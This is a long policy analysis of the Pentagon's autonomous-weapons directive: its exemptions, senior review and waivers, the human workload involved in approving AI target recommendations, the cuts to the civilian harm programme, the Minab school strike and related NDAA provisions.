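The Pentagon requires senior review of an autonomous weapon unless it fits an exemption. Two exemptions are for defensive weapons that an operator supervises and can stop. One covers weapons that protect bases, ships and other platforms with people on them against attacks that are very fast or come in large numbers, and the other covers weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations. Both apply only to weapons that target "materiel", meaning equipment, so an automatic gun that fired at people approaching a base would still need review. A third exemption is for weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which would presumably include a jammer that cuts a drone's radio link. The widest exemption covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only the targets an operator has selected.

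Senior review takes place long before combat, so the lack of time for human approval during a missile attack does not justify the defensive exemptions, though they look like a concession to that argument. A better justification is that armed forces have used such defences for decades and know them well. Patriot's record weakens this justification, because crews trusted its automatic mode too much in 2003. The system would probably fit the exemption, since its crews can stop it and it fires at missiles and aircraft to defend people on the ground. The Army could therefore propose the same weapon today, with the same automatic mode, and need no senior review.

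The directive does not cover mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides by hand, unarmed vehicles, cyber weapons or any system that is not a weapon. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the 2023 revision, said other policies already governed cyber systems and the department saw no need to add them to the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

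A service that does need approval must show mostly plans the first time and mostly results the second.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
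| Human judgement | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Demonstrations show that the weapon, its controls, doctrine and training allow it |
| Control of an attack | The weapon keeps to the intended time and area, or else stops or asks an operator; the design and plan of use account for risks to non-targets | Trained operators can understand the controls, see the system's status and switch functions off |
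| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests, including enemy action | Tests have assessed performance in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct it |
| Monitoring | Not yet required | A scheme is in place to notice changes in surroundings, data or use that could cause failures |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete |

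### One drone, with and without a pause

Suppose the Army wants a small drone that circles over a battlefield for forty minutes, looks for a certain model of air-defence truck and dives on any it finds. The drone is autonomous because it searches for a type of target rather than a particular group that an operator has selected. No exemption applies, because the drone attacks instead of defending and its warhead is lethal.

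The Army sends its request to the under secretary for policy. The reviewers must verify, among other things, that the drone will keep to the area and time its commander intended, and that the Army has considered civilian lorries similar in shape to the drone's targets. If all three reviewers approve, development begins. Before fielding the drone, the Army seeks a second approval, submitting test results, including how the drone behaved when an enemy used decoys, and evidence that operators learned its limits in training. If the Army later wants the drone to hunt fuel trucks as well, or to fly over cities, and the change is substantial, it needs both approvals again.

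An autonomous drone becomes semi-autonomous, and needs no senior review, if its designers remove the mode in which it attacks by itself and make it send an operator a picture of, say, a truck and wait for the operator to select the target. The airframe, camera, warhead and recognition software can all stay the same. The directive sets no minimum time for the operator's decision, so the operator may have eight seconds before the drone has flown past.

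The Army must still test the second drone, have lawyers review it and train its operators. The Pentagon's purchasing rules are supposed to make officials record why a weapon is exempt, once before development and once before fielding. Commanders in the field need specific approval to modify an exempt weapon to work autonomously.

However, the exemption depends on intention, because it is for weapons with no mode in which they are "intended to function" autonomously. If the drone's software could attack alone but the Army says nobody means to use it that way, an official could argue for the exemption. In a war with heavy jamming, the Army would have a strong reason to change its mind, and removing the pause might take only a software update. The service that wants the weapon also makes the first judgement about whether it needs review, since that service is responsible for submitting it. The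 working group that supports the reviewers advises on this question only when a service or agency asks. Human Rights Watch wanted the Pentagon to make clearer who decides. The definitions are also in dispute. Just Security introduced Noah Tan's July 2026 article on them by remarking that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

If war broke out while the original drone was still a prototype, the senior review could be waived. In cases of urgent military need, the directive lets the vice chairman or any of the three under secretaries ask the deputy secretary of defence for a waiver. These are the same officials who would conduct the review. The directive does not define urgent need, set an end date for the waiver or require anyone to tell the public. On a close reading, though, the waiver covers only the two approvals and the list of things to verify. The duties to test the weapon,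 review its legality and design it for human judgement are set out elsewhere in the directive and would still apply.

### Why "appropriate" stayed vague

Both versions of the drone must meet the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Pentagon does not define "appropriate", perhaps because the standard has to cover weapons as different as a ship's gun that must hit a missile within seconds and a drone that searches for forty minutes. If someone had to confirm every shot, the gun would be useless against a salvo of missiles, but a rule loose enough for the gun would require very little of the drone's operator. Reviewers instead apply the standard to how each weapon's users are expected to plan and carry out attacks. A person might exercise judgment by choosing the area, limiting the list of targets or launching the weapon, and need not confirm each shot.

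The drafters also accepted some risk. They defined minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, and added that this does not mean never engaging targets.

Such flexibility makes a breach hard to identify. An inspector could measure whether a drone waits thirty seconds for its operator. But to find that the operator's judgement fell below the appropriate level, the inspector would first have to decide what that level was, and the service could always propose a lower one. A vague standard therefore lowers the chance of detection in the earlier compliance condition. Human Rights Watch called the 2023 directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic, its partner in that review, went further in *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons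 Flawed*, warning that the directive could make such weapons easier to develop.

The critics' phrase "meaningful human control" also needs defining, because it can be enforced only when a rule states how much time, information and power to intervene a person must have. The Pentagon's text includes some requirements an inspector could check, such as that relevant staff must be able to audit and explain a weapon's technologies and data sources. But it sets no minimum time for a decision and no limit on how many weapons one operator may supervise.

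The 2023 revision left the standard in place. Horowitz told Breaking Defense that it was "not a major policy change" and was partly meant to make the language clearer. The Pentagon's announcement, *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'*, gives some ordinary reasons for the revision, including that the department has to reissue its directives within certain periods. The original directive, from November 2012, came from a working group led by Paul Scharre. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre 2023), the research institute CNAS described the revision as the first major update since then.

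Officials lengthened the text from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles for AI, a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs review, and the working group. According to Breaking Defense, the revision turned an "amorphous" process into one that officials can carry out, but imposed no major new limits. The Arms Control Association thought the clearer process was intended to help autonomous weapons win approval. It probably does, since a programme manager who knows what the reviewers want can plan for it. But it also helps anyone who wants to ask whether a review took place, because officials can less plausibly claim than in 2012 that nobody knew how to conduct one.

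### How many weapons have gone through it

Nobody outside the government can say how often the procedure has been used. Human Rights Watch reports that in 2019 the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, knew of no weapon that had gone through senior review in the seven years since the first directive. Five days after the Pentagon issued the new version in January 2023, campaigners at a briefing asked an official whether any weapon had been reviewed under the old one, and he said he could not comment on individual systems. No later official count of reviews is public, nor is any figure for waivers.

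A public count of zero has several possible explanations. The services may have built nothing that needed review, because the exemptions cover most of what they wanted. They may have avoided the most autonomous designs to avoid the review, in which case the requirement restrained them even though no review took place. Or officials may have approved weapons in secret. Human Rights Watch would presumably welcome the second possibility and object to the third, but it has no way to tell which happened. The Pentagon could publish yearly totals of reviews, refusals and waivers without naming a weapon, so its refusal to discuss individual systems does not explain why it hasn't published those totals.

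### When the software only recommends

The directive covers only weapons, so an AI decision-support program on a headquarters computer is not subject to this procedure. Building the program into a weapon would not trigger senior review either, as long as an operator still decided which targets to select. Under the directive's definitions, such a weapon is semi-autonomous even if it finds, tracks and identifies potential targets, cues them to the operator and ranks the ones selected.

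The Pentagon is buying more of this software. In June 2026 it announced AI tools for battle management, decision support and targeting. Its chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, promised to keep human judgement "at the center of every targeting decision", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. How much judgement people can exercise over each decision depends largely on staffing and workload.

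Suppose a program recommends 240 targets an hour to a headquarters with four reviewers, each of whom works without a break. The time for each recommendation is

(4 reviewers × 3,600 seconds) ÷ 240 recommendations = 60 seconds

An update then doubles the number of targets the program recommends. If the headquarters gets no more staff, they have 30 seconds to review each recommendation. A person still approves every target, and no rule has changed.

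Return to 240 an hour and suppose that 12 of the recommendations are wrong. Reviewers who spend five minutes on each might catch ten of those, while reviewers with one minute might catch four. Giving every recommendation five minutes takes 20 reviewers:

240 × 5 minutes = 1,200 minutes = 20 hours of work in every hour

Two wrong targets an hour get through with 20 reviewers, and eight get through with four. The approval log would be misleading because it would show ten rejections an hour for the larger staff and only four for the smaller one, so a superior who read it might conclude that the smaller staff had better software. These catch rates are guesses. Only tests in which reviewers work under realistic pressure, on cases whose answers the testers know, could provide real ones.

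More time helps only if the reviewer has something to compare with the recommendation. The strike on the school in Minab shows what kind of information can matter, although nobody has established that AI helped select the target. According to Military Times, the school building was inside the perimeter of the neighbouring Iranian base until a wall went up sometime between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website and was active on social media. A reviewer with only an old record of the compound could have studied it at length without seeing the mistake, but a quick search for the building might have revealed the school.

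### "The approval button"

Members of Congress heard much the same concern in September 2026, at a Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission hearing on military AI and human rights. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, testified that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She said the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system's recommendation. She also said AI had cut some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and she doubted that one person supervising several systems could notice a wrong recommendation fast enough to stop it. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA added that, at such speeds, it may be hard to establish afterwards whether anyone had really thought about a strike.

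This was expert opinion, with no measurements of how often reviewers miss errors, but it does answer officials' frequent claim that "a human approves every strike." That claim describes who is responsible. To show that the human had control, the Pentagon would need evidence about that person's workload, the information they had, and their record of stopping bad strikes.

The commission opened the hearing with an incident from Kirkuk in 2004. Nick Ellison, an Army squad leader, came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He saw panic in one man's eyes and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. The story is a good argument for keeping a person in the decision, but Ellison could see the men up close. An officer who approves targets from a distant headquarters may have only a label, a score and an aerial picture, and a rule requiring that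 officer's approval will not provide the kind of information Ellison had.

Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, told the commission that policymakers should look beyond how autonomous a system is and also ask whether it relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular setting, and whether anyone can audit its decisions later. By that standard, a recommendation program might need more scrutiny than a simple automatic gun. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, warned against blaming AI for every problem, since it can also help staff verify intelligence and notice changes in imagery. He pointed out that if commanders have decided to accept a certain level of civilian harm, the machine works within limits that people set.

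Mysyshyn wanted tests of whether operators can interrupt a system and whether investigators can trace its decisions. On paper, the Pentagon already requires much of this for weapons. One way to close the gap would be to extend the same testing and auditing requirements to software that recommends targets. Requiring three top officials to review such software, as if it were a new weapon, would be much harder to defend because developers may change it every few weeks. The reviewers would have to approve updates they had no time to understand, or the updates would stop.

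### What a rule leaves in the files

Even a weak review produces documents that an inspector general or a congressional committee can request. When a service submits the drone that attacks by itself, the officials who approve it take responsibility for specific statements about it, and lawyers write an opinion. If the service instead claims an exemption, there should be a document explaining why. The review also allows an official who wants to stop a bad design to cite a requirement instead of a personal doubt. Senator Gallego used the directive to question the Pentagon in June 2026. According to his office, his letter asked, among other things, whether the Pentagon had told allies about autonomous weapons stationed in their territory or passing through it.

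A recommendation program has no similar set of papers, which makes later questions harder to answer. In March 2026 more than 120 House Democrats asked whether the Pentagon had used its Maven software to identify the Minab school as a target. By the September hearing, the Pentagon had still not released its investigators' findings. Klasing proposed adding AI's role to the yearly reports on civilian casualties that Congress already requires. Feldstein asked whether the Pentagon was even collecting data on how accurate its thousands of strikes had been.

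But an organisation can also produce the paperwork and change little else. Several of the items that reviewers verify are plans, and it is easier to confirm that a plan exists than that it is good. The Patriot crews also had certificates. Once a weapon is approved, a spokesperson can answer any criticism by saying that it passed a rigorous review, and critics cannot check this because the papers are secret.

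GAO found signs of this gap when it surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The projects included tools that identify targets, process surveillance and support tactical decisions. Most of the teams had taken "at least initial steps" to follow the six principles for responsible AI in a 2021 Pentagon memo. But four of the ten officials told GAO that their projects' requirements did not align with those principles, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the systems after deployment.

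Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Still, a team that has taken initial steps can report progress even if its requirements ignore the principles. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the principles come from a memo, not a department instruction. For a weapon that needs senior review, the reviewers must confirm before fielding that a monitoring scheme is in place. An official who doesn't know whether there will be one could not honestly tell them there is. Where it applies, the more formal rule therefore requires a check that the statement of principles does not.

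### The complaint that reviews take too long

Officials who want weapons sooner see the same paperwork as the problem. A spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force said the task force "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving ..." (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). Soldiers may die if a base has no defence against drones because a lawyer in another state has not finished a legal review.

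Hegseth's memo of 28 September 2026 contains several measures to speed up the approval of counter-drone weapons. According to ExecutiveGov, lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. Services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. If one part of the government has already tested or cleared a component, other parts must use the existing documents. Where tests point to a low or manageable risk, officials are to grant temporary or conditional approvals while the longer paperwork continues.

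Some of this would not weaken human control, since a second service that repeats an identical test learns little. The ten-day limit on legal reviews is riskier. A legal review must establish whether a weapon is consistent with domestic and international law, particularly the law of war. Ten days may be enough for a net launcher or another version of a familiar gun, but it may be too short for a weapon that picks targets with learned software, because the lawyers depend on engineers to tell them how it fails. The ten days start only when the lawyers have the required information, which protects them if they can decide what is required and send back an incomplete file. Temporary approvals are risky for a different reason. Units come to rely on a weapon, and an official who later wants to withdraw it will have to take it away from people under attack.

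The counter-drone case is weak evidence against senior review in particular, because a supervised weapon that shoots down drones to protect a base is normally already exempt from it. The delays Hegseth described came from permission to connect to networks, allocation of radio frequencies, safety checks and legal opinions. Since the Pentagon publishes nothing about senior reviews, outsiders cannot show either that the reviews have delayed a useful weapon or that they are quick.

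### The update ordered in June 2026

The White House has supported faster adoption of AI in general terms. In its June memorandum, NSPM-11, it ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and a review every year. It blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed AI adoption, and it also accused America's competitors of using autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight.

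The President gave the drafters of the new directive two aims that may conflict. The White House wants to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also wants rigorous testing and AI systems that people can control. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A supervisor on the loop would meet that definition, and so might someone who noticed an error after the first strike and prevented the second. The public text refers to respecting the chain of command but does not include the phrase "human judgment". The Pentagon may still keep that phrase in the directive. Dropping it would loosen control much more clearly than speeding up reviews would.

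The memorandum could also affect decision-support software. It gave other officials the same 90 days to write a policy on how agencies govern AI in national security systems, and gave the defence secretary and intelligence chiefs 120 days to propose standard testing methods. Depending on what officials write, the policy and testing methods could cover programs that Directive 3000.09 leaves out.

Outside readers of the order mostly expected looser rules. The law firm Crowell & Moring thought it might signal a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC said the order paid "lip service" to constitutional rights. Neither could have seen a revised directive, so both were reacting to the order to revise it.

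The deadline for the update was 3 September 2026. No reliable public source shows whether the Pentagon issued it by then or in the following three months, or what it changed. The Military Times report on the September hearing, held about two weeks after the deadline, still treated the 2023 directive as the rule in force, but this is weak evidence because a reporter would naturally rely on the latest public version. Vincent's 2 December article on the Autonomous Warfare Command did not mention a new directive, but it was about the command's timetable. The Pentagon may also have issued the update without announcing it, as it did with its April targeting doctrine. Some of the new policy may be in the memorandum's classified annex.

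Until the Senate's plan to write the review into law succeeds, the department's leaders can shorten the list of weapons that need approval, let a lower official sign or widen the grounds for a waiver without a vote. Yearly reviews will give them regular opportunities to make such changes. Reformers will also have more opportunities to seek changes than they did when a decade could pass between major revisions, but only if somebody tells them what the current text is. Units may have trouble keeping up too. The joint training standards for drones went fourteen years without a revision, and at a similar pace instructors would be teaching a directive that the Pentagon had since rewritten several times.

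## How an adopted reform can lose its staff and money

If Congress wrote the review of autonomous weapons into law, a defence secretary could no longer abolish it by signing a new directive, but the Pentagon could still leave it understaffed. Congress has already protected the Pentagon's programme for preventing and responding to civilian harm by law, yet the programme lost much of its staff and money while the law stayed the same. The programme covers military operations with or without AI. It matters for human control because an officer who approves a target needs to know who lives around it, and somebody has to find out afterwards whether the approval was a mistake.

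### From the Kabul strike to an action plan

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military had mistaken the driver of the targeted car, who worked for an American aid organisation, for a militant. The Pentagon defended the strike until reporters reconstructed the man's day, then admitted the mistake. Journalists and aid groups had already spent years documenting civilian deaths that the military had missed or played down.

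Between 2013 and March 2022, the RAND Corporation, the Joint Staff, the Pentagon's own inspectors and others produced nine studies that shaped the eventual reform. Congress also required the Pentagon, in the defence law for 2019, to put a senior civilian in charge of policy on civilian casualties. In January 2022 Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered an action plan, which he released that August. According to GAO, the plan took up 61 of the studies' 68 recommendations.

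The Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan had 11 objectives, divided into 133 actions, with a deadline of September 2025. It created posts in the combatant commands and the services for studying the civilian surroundings of military operations and assessing reports of harm. It also planned a data platform to store those reports in a standard form. A steering committee oversaw the work, and one of its three chairs was the comptroller, who manages the defence department's budget. The Army set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to supply expertise so that each command did not have to maintain its own. In the defence law for 2023, Congress required the defence secretary to operate the centre.

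Some of the actions dealt directly with decisions to strike. The Army restarted a course for red teams, staff who challenge a plan's assumptions, including what planners believe a building to be. The Joint Staff was also supposed to standardise the words officers use for degrees of certainty. It spread a common vocabulary through joint doctrine but did not set how confident an officer must be before treating a target as positively identified, so two commands could use the same words and still fire at different levels of certainty. The Joint Staff replied to critics that the reform plan had asked only for common terms, which is a fair reading of its wording.

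### What the inspectors found

The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, reviewed the programme from October 2024 to September 2025 and published its report in May 2026. Its inspectors asked the commands, services and intelligence agencies for evidence on all 133 actions, visited the centre and the Joint Special Operations Command, and met nine outside organisations. Pentagon policy officials would not let them observe a steering committee meeting or use the department's tool for tracking progress.

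The inspectors assessed the programme in February 2025 and again that July. In between, several parts of it had stopped.

| Part of the programme | Position in early 2025 | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Steering committee | Had met seven times since December 2022 | Had held no further meeting by September 2025 |
| Staff in the commands | Most commands had coordinators and teams to assess harm, though few had exercised the teams | Many people left or moved to other work, and the 2026 budget proposal largely removed the money for their posts |
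| Center of Excellence | Was training staff, doing research and helping commands | Lost large numbers of staff and several leaders |
| Data platform | The Army had completed three of five trial releases | The Army stopped paying for it, and it missed its delivery date of 1 October 2025 |
| Command policies | Five of ten commands had drafts | One command finished its policy in May 2025, while some parts of the department held theirs back |
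| Red-team course | The first class had finished in October 2023 | The Army stopped funding the instructors |

In February the inspectors rated seven objectives "mostly complete" and four "partially complete", although an appendix to their report gives the counts as six and five. By July they considered all eleven at risk, and none was fully in place by the September deadline.

Even the February ratings were generous, because an action counted as mostly complete if more than half of the organisations responsible for it had finished or were on track to finish, even if late. An objective counted as mostly complete if more than half of its actions did. In principle, an objective could get that rating before any command had finished anything. The inspectors described the data platform as on track for October, but users who tested it had found it unusable.

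The programme was therefore weak before anyone tried to cut it. Fourteen parts of the department told the inspectors they had trouble hiring and training qualified people. The steering committee did not say which offices were responsible for which actions until December 2024, and some of its answers were as vague as "combatant commands". Late standards also held up the Pentagon's assessments of how well allies protect civilians. The first assessments were due in the 2023 fiscal year, but the policy office did not finish the standards for them until October 2024. These delays left much of the work unfinished when a new administration arrived in January 2025.

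The review has some limits as evidence. The public version is partly redacted and does not give the number of staff lost. Most of its evidence predates the war with Iran, so it does not establish how many people were still doing this work when the war began. The Joint Staff disputed several findings and insisted that the committee had met regularly and tracked progress, but the inspectors answered that the Joint Staff had supplied no new evidence. The Intercept (2026) reported in May that the centre's former chief of harm assessments called the review a "whitewash" that played down the damage. Just Security notes that the review was finished during upheaval in the inspector general system, including the dismissal of the Pentagon's own inspector general, but finds that many of its conclusions agree with earlier research by CIVIC, a group that works to protect civilians in war.

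### Stopping without a decision

In February 2025 the acting under secretary for policy and the secretary of the Army each proposed that Hegseth abolish the centre or shrink it considerably. The Army also wanted to scrap the action plan and the department's instruction on civilian harm. In May the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the centre. Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General, but much of the programme had already stopped. An official at one command said the command had largely given up its staff and duties for the programme by March 2025. An official at another command did not want to spend resources on a programme that might change significantly.

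That official was behaving sensibly from the command's point of view. Suppose that finishing a policy takes a command 6 units of staff work and is worth 10 if the programme survives. If officials put the chance of survival at 90 per cent, the expected value is 9, which exceeds the work required, so they finish the policy. If a proposal to abolish the programme lowers the chance to 40 per cent, the expected value falls to 4, and they put the draft aside. Every command that stops work makes the programme look less likely to survive, which gives the others a reason to stop too. The programme can therefore stall without anyone signing an order that a court or a committee could challenge.

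The reform's design made this easier. Congress required a policy on civilian casualties, and the Pentagon issued one in December 2023 as Instruction 3000.17. Under the instruction, officials would carry out the policy through the phases of the action plan, which depended on yearly budgets, on people staying in their jobs and on three senior officials calling meetings. Congress had protected the policy and the centre, but the department could let the rest lapse. The centre also relied on the unfinished data platform for three of the nine purposes Congress had given it.

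The inspectors concluded that the department "may not comply" with its own legally required policy. Representative Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, was blunter at a hearing, telling the Army's leader, "You are in violation of the law right now" (Army Times, *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*). In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren and nine other lawmakers wrote to Hegseth that the administration had defunded civilian protection, "potentially in violation of federal law", according to an August article in The Intercept (2026).

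Unlike the open Minuteman locks, the missing staff and cancelled meetings were easy for inspectors and legislators to see, but the department faced no penalty for these failures. When it declined to act on the inspectors' recommendations, they could mark them "unresolved" and ask for a better answer. Congress can do more because it controls the budget, but a law requiring a centre to exist does not by itself make anyone fill its posts.

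### The case for the cuts

Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, answered the inspectors in December 2025. He argued that the Pentagon had obeyed one law by naming the senior official it called for, and was obeying the other because the centre still had full-time staff. He saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance. He wrote that it was prudent to make sure the centre and the policy reflected "the current leadership's priorities and direction". He expected a review of the centre to finish in January 2026 and a review of the policy to finish by the end of that year.

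Elected leaders are entitled to change their predecessors' priorities, and no law obliges them to keep every post in a 2022 plan. Colby's legal argument is weaker. The inspectors pointed out that the senior official must also oversee compliance with the policy, including uniform record-keeping and investigations of reported harm. If any number of full-time staff satisfied the law on the centre, a handful who could not do the work Congress had listed would be enough.

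Supporters of the cuts also claim that commanders can handle these duties themselves. The law of war already requires commanders to distinguish civilians from fighters and take precautions, and a separate office may tempt them to treat civilian harm as someone else's job. Some commanders do appear to be taking responsibility for it. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, told Congress in 2026 that his command was working on civilian-harm mitigation. In October it held a symposium on the subject with technical experts and some foreign allies, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon also added material on civilian harm to the targeting doctrine it approved in April.

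But the centre existed partly so that commands would not need their own specialists, and the commands lost specialists at the same time. Most commands had not carried out strikes recently and had less experience to draw on. New doctrine doesn't replace specialists, because a commander who follows it still needs staff who can study a neighbourhood.

Some of the strongest objections to the cuts came from inside the military. Officials in the Joint Staff and the commands told the inspectors that losing the money and staff would raise the risk of civilian deaths, failed strikes and damaged alliances, and that hitting the wrong target wastes munitions. Military benefits had helped get the nuclear locks adopted, but they did not protect this programme, perhaps because nobody could put a figure on them. In March 2024, under the previous administration, GAO had recommended that the Pentagon set goals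 and measures for the plan's effect, but the Pentagon disagreed. When new leaders asked what the programme was worth, its defenders could count posts and policies but could not show how many deaths it had prevented.

### Fewer people to test the weapons

Testing has a similar weakness. A proposed cut would remove two-thirds of the staff at DOT&E, the operational test office that once asked for friendly aircraft to be included in Patriot exercises. Directive 3000.09 would still require realistic tests of autonomous weapons, but if the office's workload stayed the same, each remaining person would have three times as much to oversee.

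The workload is more likely to grow than shrink as the Pentagon buys more autonomous drones and frequently updated targeting software. Testing the human part of such a system is also expensive. Military Times reports that Mysyshyn also wanted tests to cover reliability, bias and civilian protection under realistic time pressure. Those tests require trained operators and enough repetitions to distinguish a design flaw from an operator's poor performance on a given day.

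One argument for a smaller office is that the services already run their own tests, and repeated testing can keep a useful weapon from troops for years, as it did with the Navy's unmanned helicopter. Cutting duplicate tests could save time without making anyone less safe. But the services also want the weapons, and the 2006 warning that Patriot crews were not ready for the upgrade came from independent evaluators. An independent office with too few people might have to accept the services' results without checking them.

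### The school in Minab

The American strike on the Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab took place on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran. Counts of the dead differ. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) gives at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers. Those figures come from the news outlet Drop Site, whose reporters spoke to teachers, parents and rescuers. Bloomberg counts more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children. UN and Iranian officials put the total at 168 or more.

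President Trump at first said, without evidence, that Iran was responsible. A preliminary Pentagon inquiry found the United States responsible, but by July the administration had neither directly accepted the blame nor released the findings, the Associated Press (2026) reported. In October, officials said the full investigation had been nearly complete for several months, according to The Straits Times. Advisers to Hegseth had told staff they meant to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest. The Pentagon officially said the investigation was continuing. No release had been reported by early December.

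The most detailed account of the causes is a September Bloomberg investigation based on more than two dozen current and former officials who spoke anonymously. According to NDTV's summary in *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, the military's main intelligence database had listed the site for years as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A commercial satellite image from 2018, taken after the wall between the school and the base was built, showed a football pitch and play markings. Some American analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database. The Decoder reports that when Bloomberg asked about the database's flaws, the Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs it, did not directly address them.

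The role of AI is less clear. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and blamed "human error in wartime". *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who said much the same. But Bloomberg's sources said in September that over-reliance on AI had contributed. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, they meant that some Central Command staff had expected Palantir's Maven software to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

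The two explanations are compatible. If staff relied on Maven to flag an outdated record and it did not, that was both human error and automation bias. But no published official finding confirms that this happened. It is also not established whether Maven proposed the school as a target or only displayed a record people had already chosen. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a preliminary military assessment that the school was on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but still calls AI's role in the strike unclear. NDTV's headline attributes the strike to an AI "kill chain", which goes beyond the evidence. Lawfare argues that the main fault lay in how the Pentagon selects targets, whether or not AI was involved.

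Bloomberg's sources also blamed the cuts in civilian-protection staff and a rushed schedule in which American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Outsiders cannot check how much either contributed. The database entry was already wrong in 2019, and nobody corrected it while the civilian-harm programme was growing. The programme might have caught the error once planners began preparing for war, or it might have missed it again. It could have helped only if it had staff who could get the 2019 notes to the planners.

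The cuts are more clearly connected to what happened after the strike. In May, The Intercept reported that the commander overseeing the war had dismissed reports of civilian casualties and said the United States had no way to corroborate reported strikes on hospitals and schools. The data platform could have helped with such checks if the Army had fixed and finished it. Military investigators can examine a single well-known case without the platform, as they did at Minab, but it would have been more useful for comparing many smaller incidents and noticing recurring errors.

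Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. A UN fact-finding mission, whose report is not binding, found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks at Minab and in the city of Lamerd. Congress could compel the Pentagon to disclose more, and both chambers have drafted provisions to obtain the report from the Minab investigation. The House version would give the Pentagon 30 days after the report is complete to hand it over, but the Pentagon maintains that the investigation is ongoing.

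## How proposals are bargained into law in Congress

Both versions of this year's NDAA, the yearly defence law, contain the provisions on the Minab report. The Senate version also contains rules on autonomous weapons and military AI, which the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026. Six months later it was still unclear whether those rules would become law, largely because the parties were fighting over the war with Iran and the size of the defence budget.

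### Why military AI rules travel in the defence bill

Most bills in Congress never get a vote, but the NDAA nearly always does. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, told reporters in July that Congress had passed one every year for 65 years. A senator who gets a provision into it doesn't need separate floor time, and colleagues who dislike the provision must accept it or vote against a bill that also raises soldiers' pay. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the NDAA has "quietly become" one of Congress's most powerful tools for shaping AI policy. In the fiscal 2026 NDAA, Congress told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI and develop a standard way to assess the AI models it uses.

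A provision can die at any of six stages.

| Stage | Who can remove or weaken a provision | What happened to the fiscal 2027 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Committee drafting | The chair, who controls the first draft, or a majority of the committee | The House committee approved its bill 44–12 on 4 June, and the Senate committee approved its own 18–9 about a week later |
| House floor | The Rules Committee, which chooses the amendments members may vote on, then a majority | The House rejected the first plan for debate 198–224, then passed the bill 216–212 on 22 July |
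| Senate floor | Any 41 senators, by refusing to let debate begin or end | A motion to begin debate won 50–46 on 14 July, ten votes short of the 60 it needed |
| Negotiation between the chambers | The "Big Four" (the chair and senior minority member of each committee), their staff and party leaders | Staff began work in September |
| Final votes | Majorities in both chambers, who normally take or leave the whole text | Had not happened by 3 December |
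| Signature | The President, by a veto or the threat of one, unless two-thirds of each chamber override him | President Trump vetoed the fiscal 2021 bill and Congress overrode him |

Most of the vote counts come from *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Williams's *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (2026) gives the same result for the House vote, but MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports it as 219–206.

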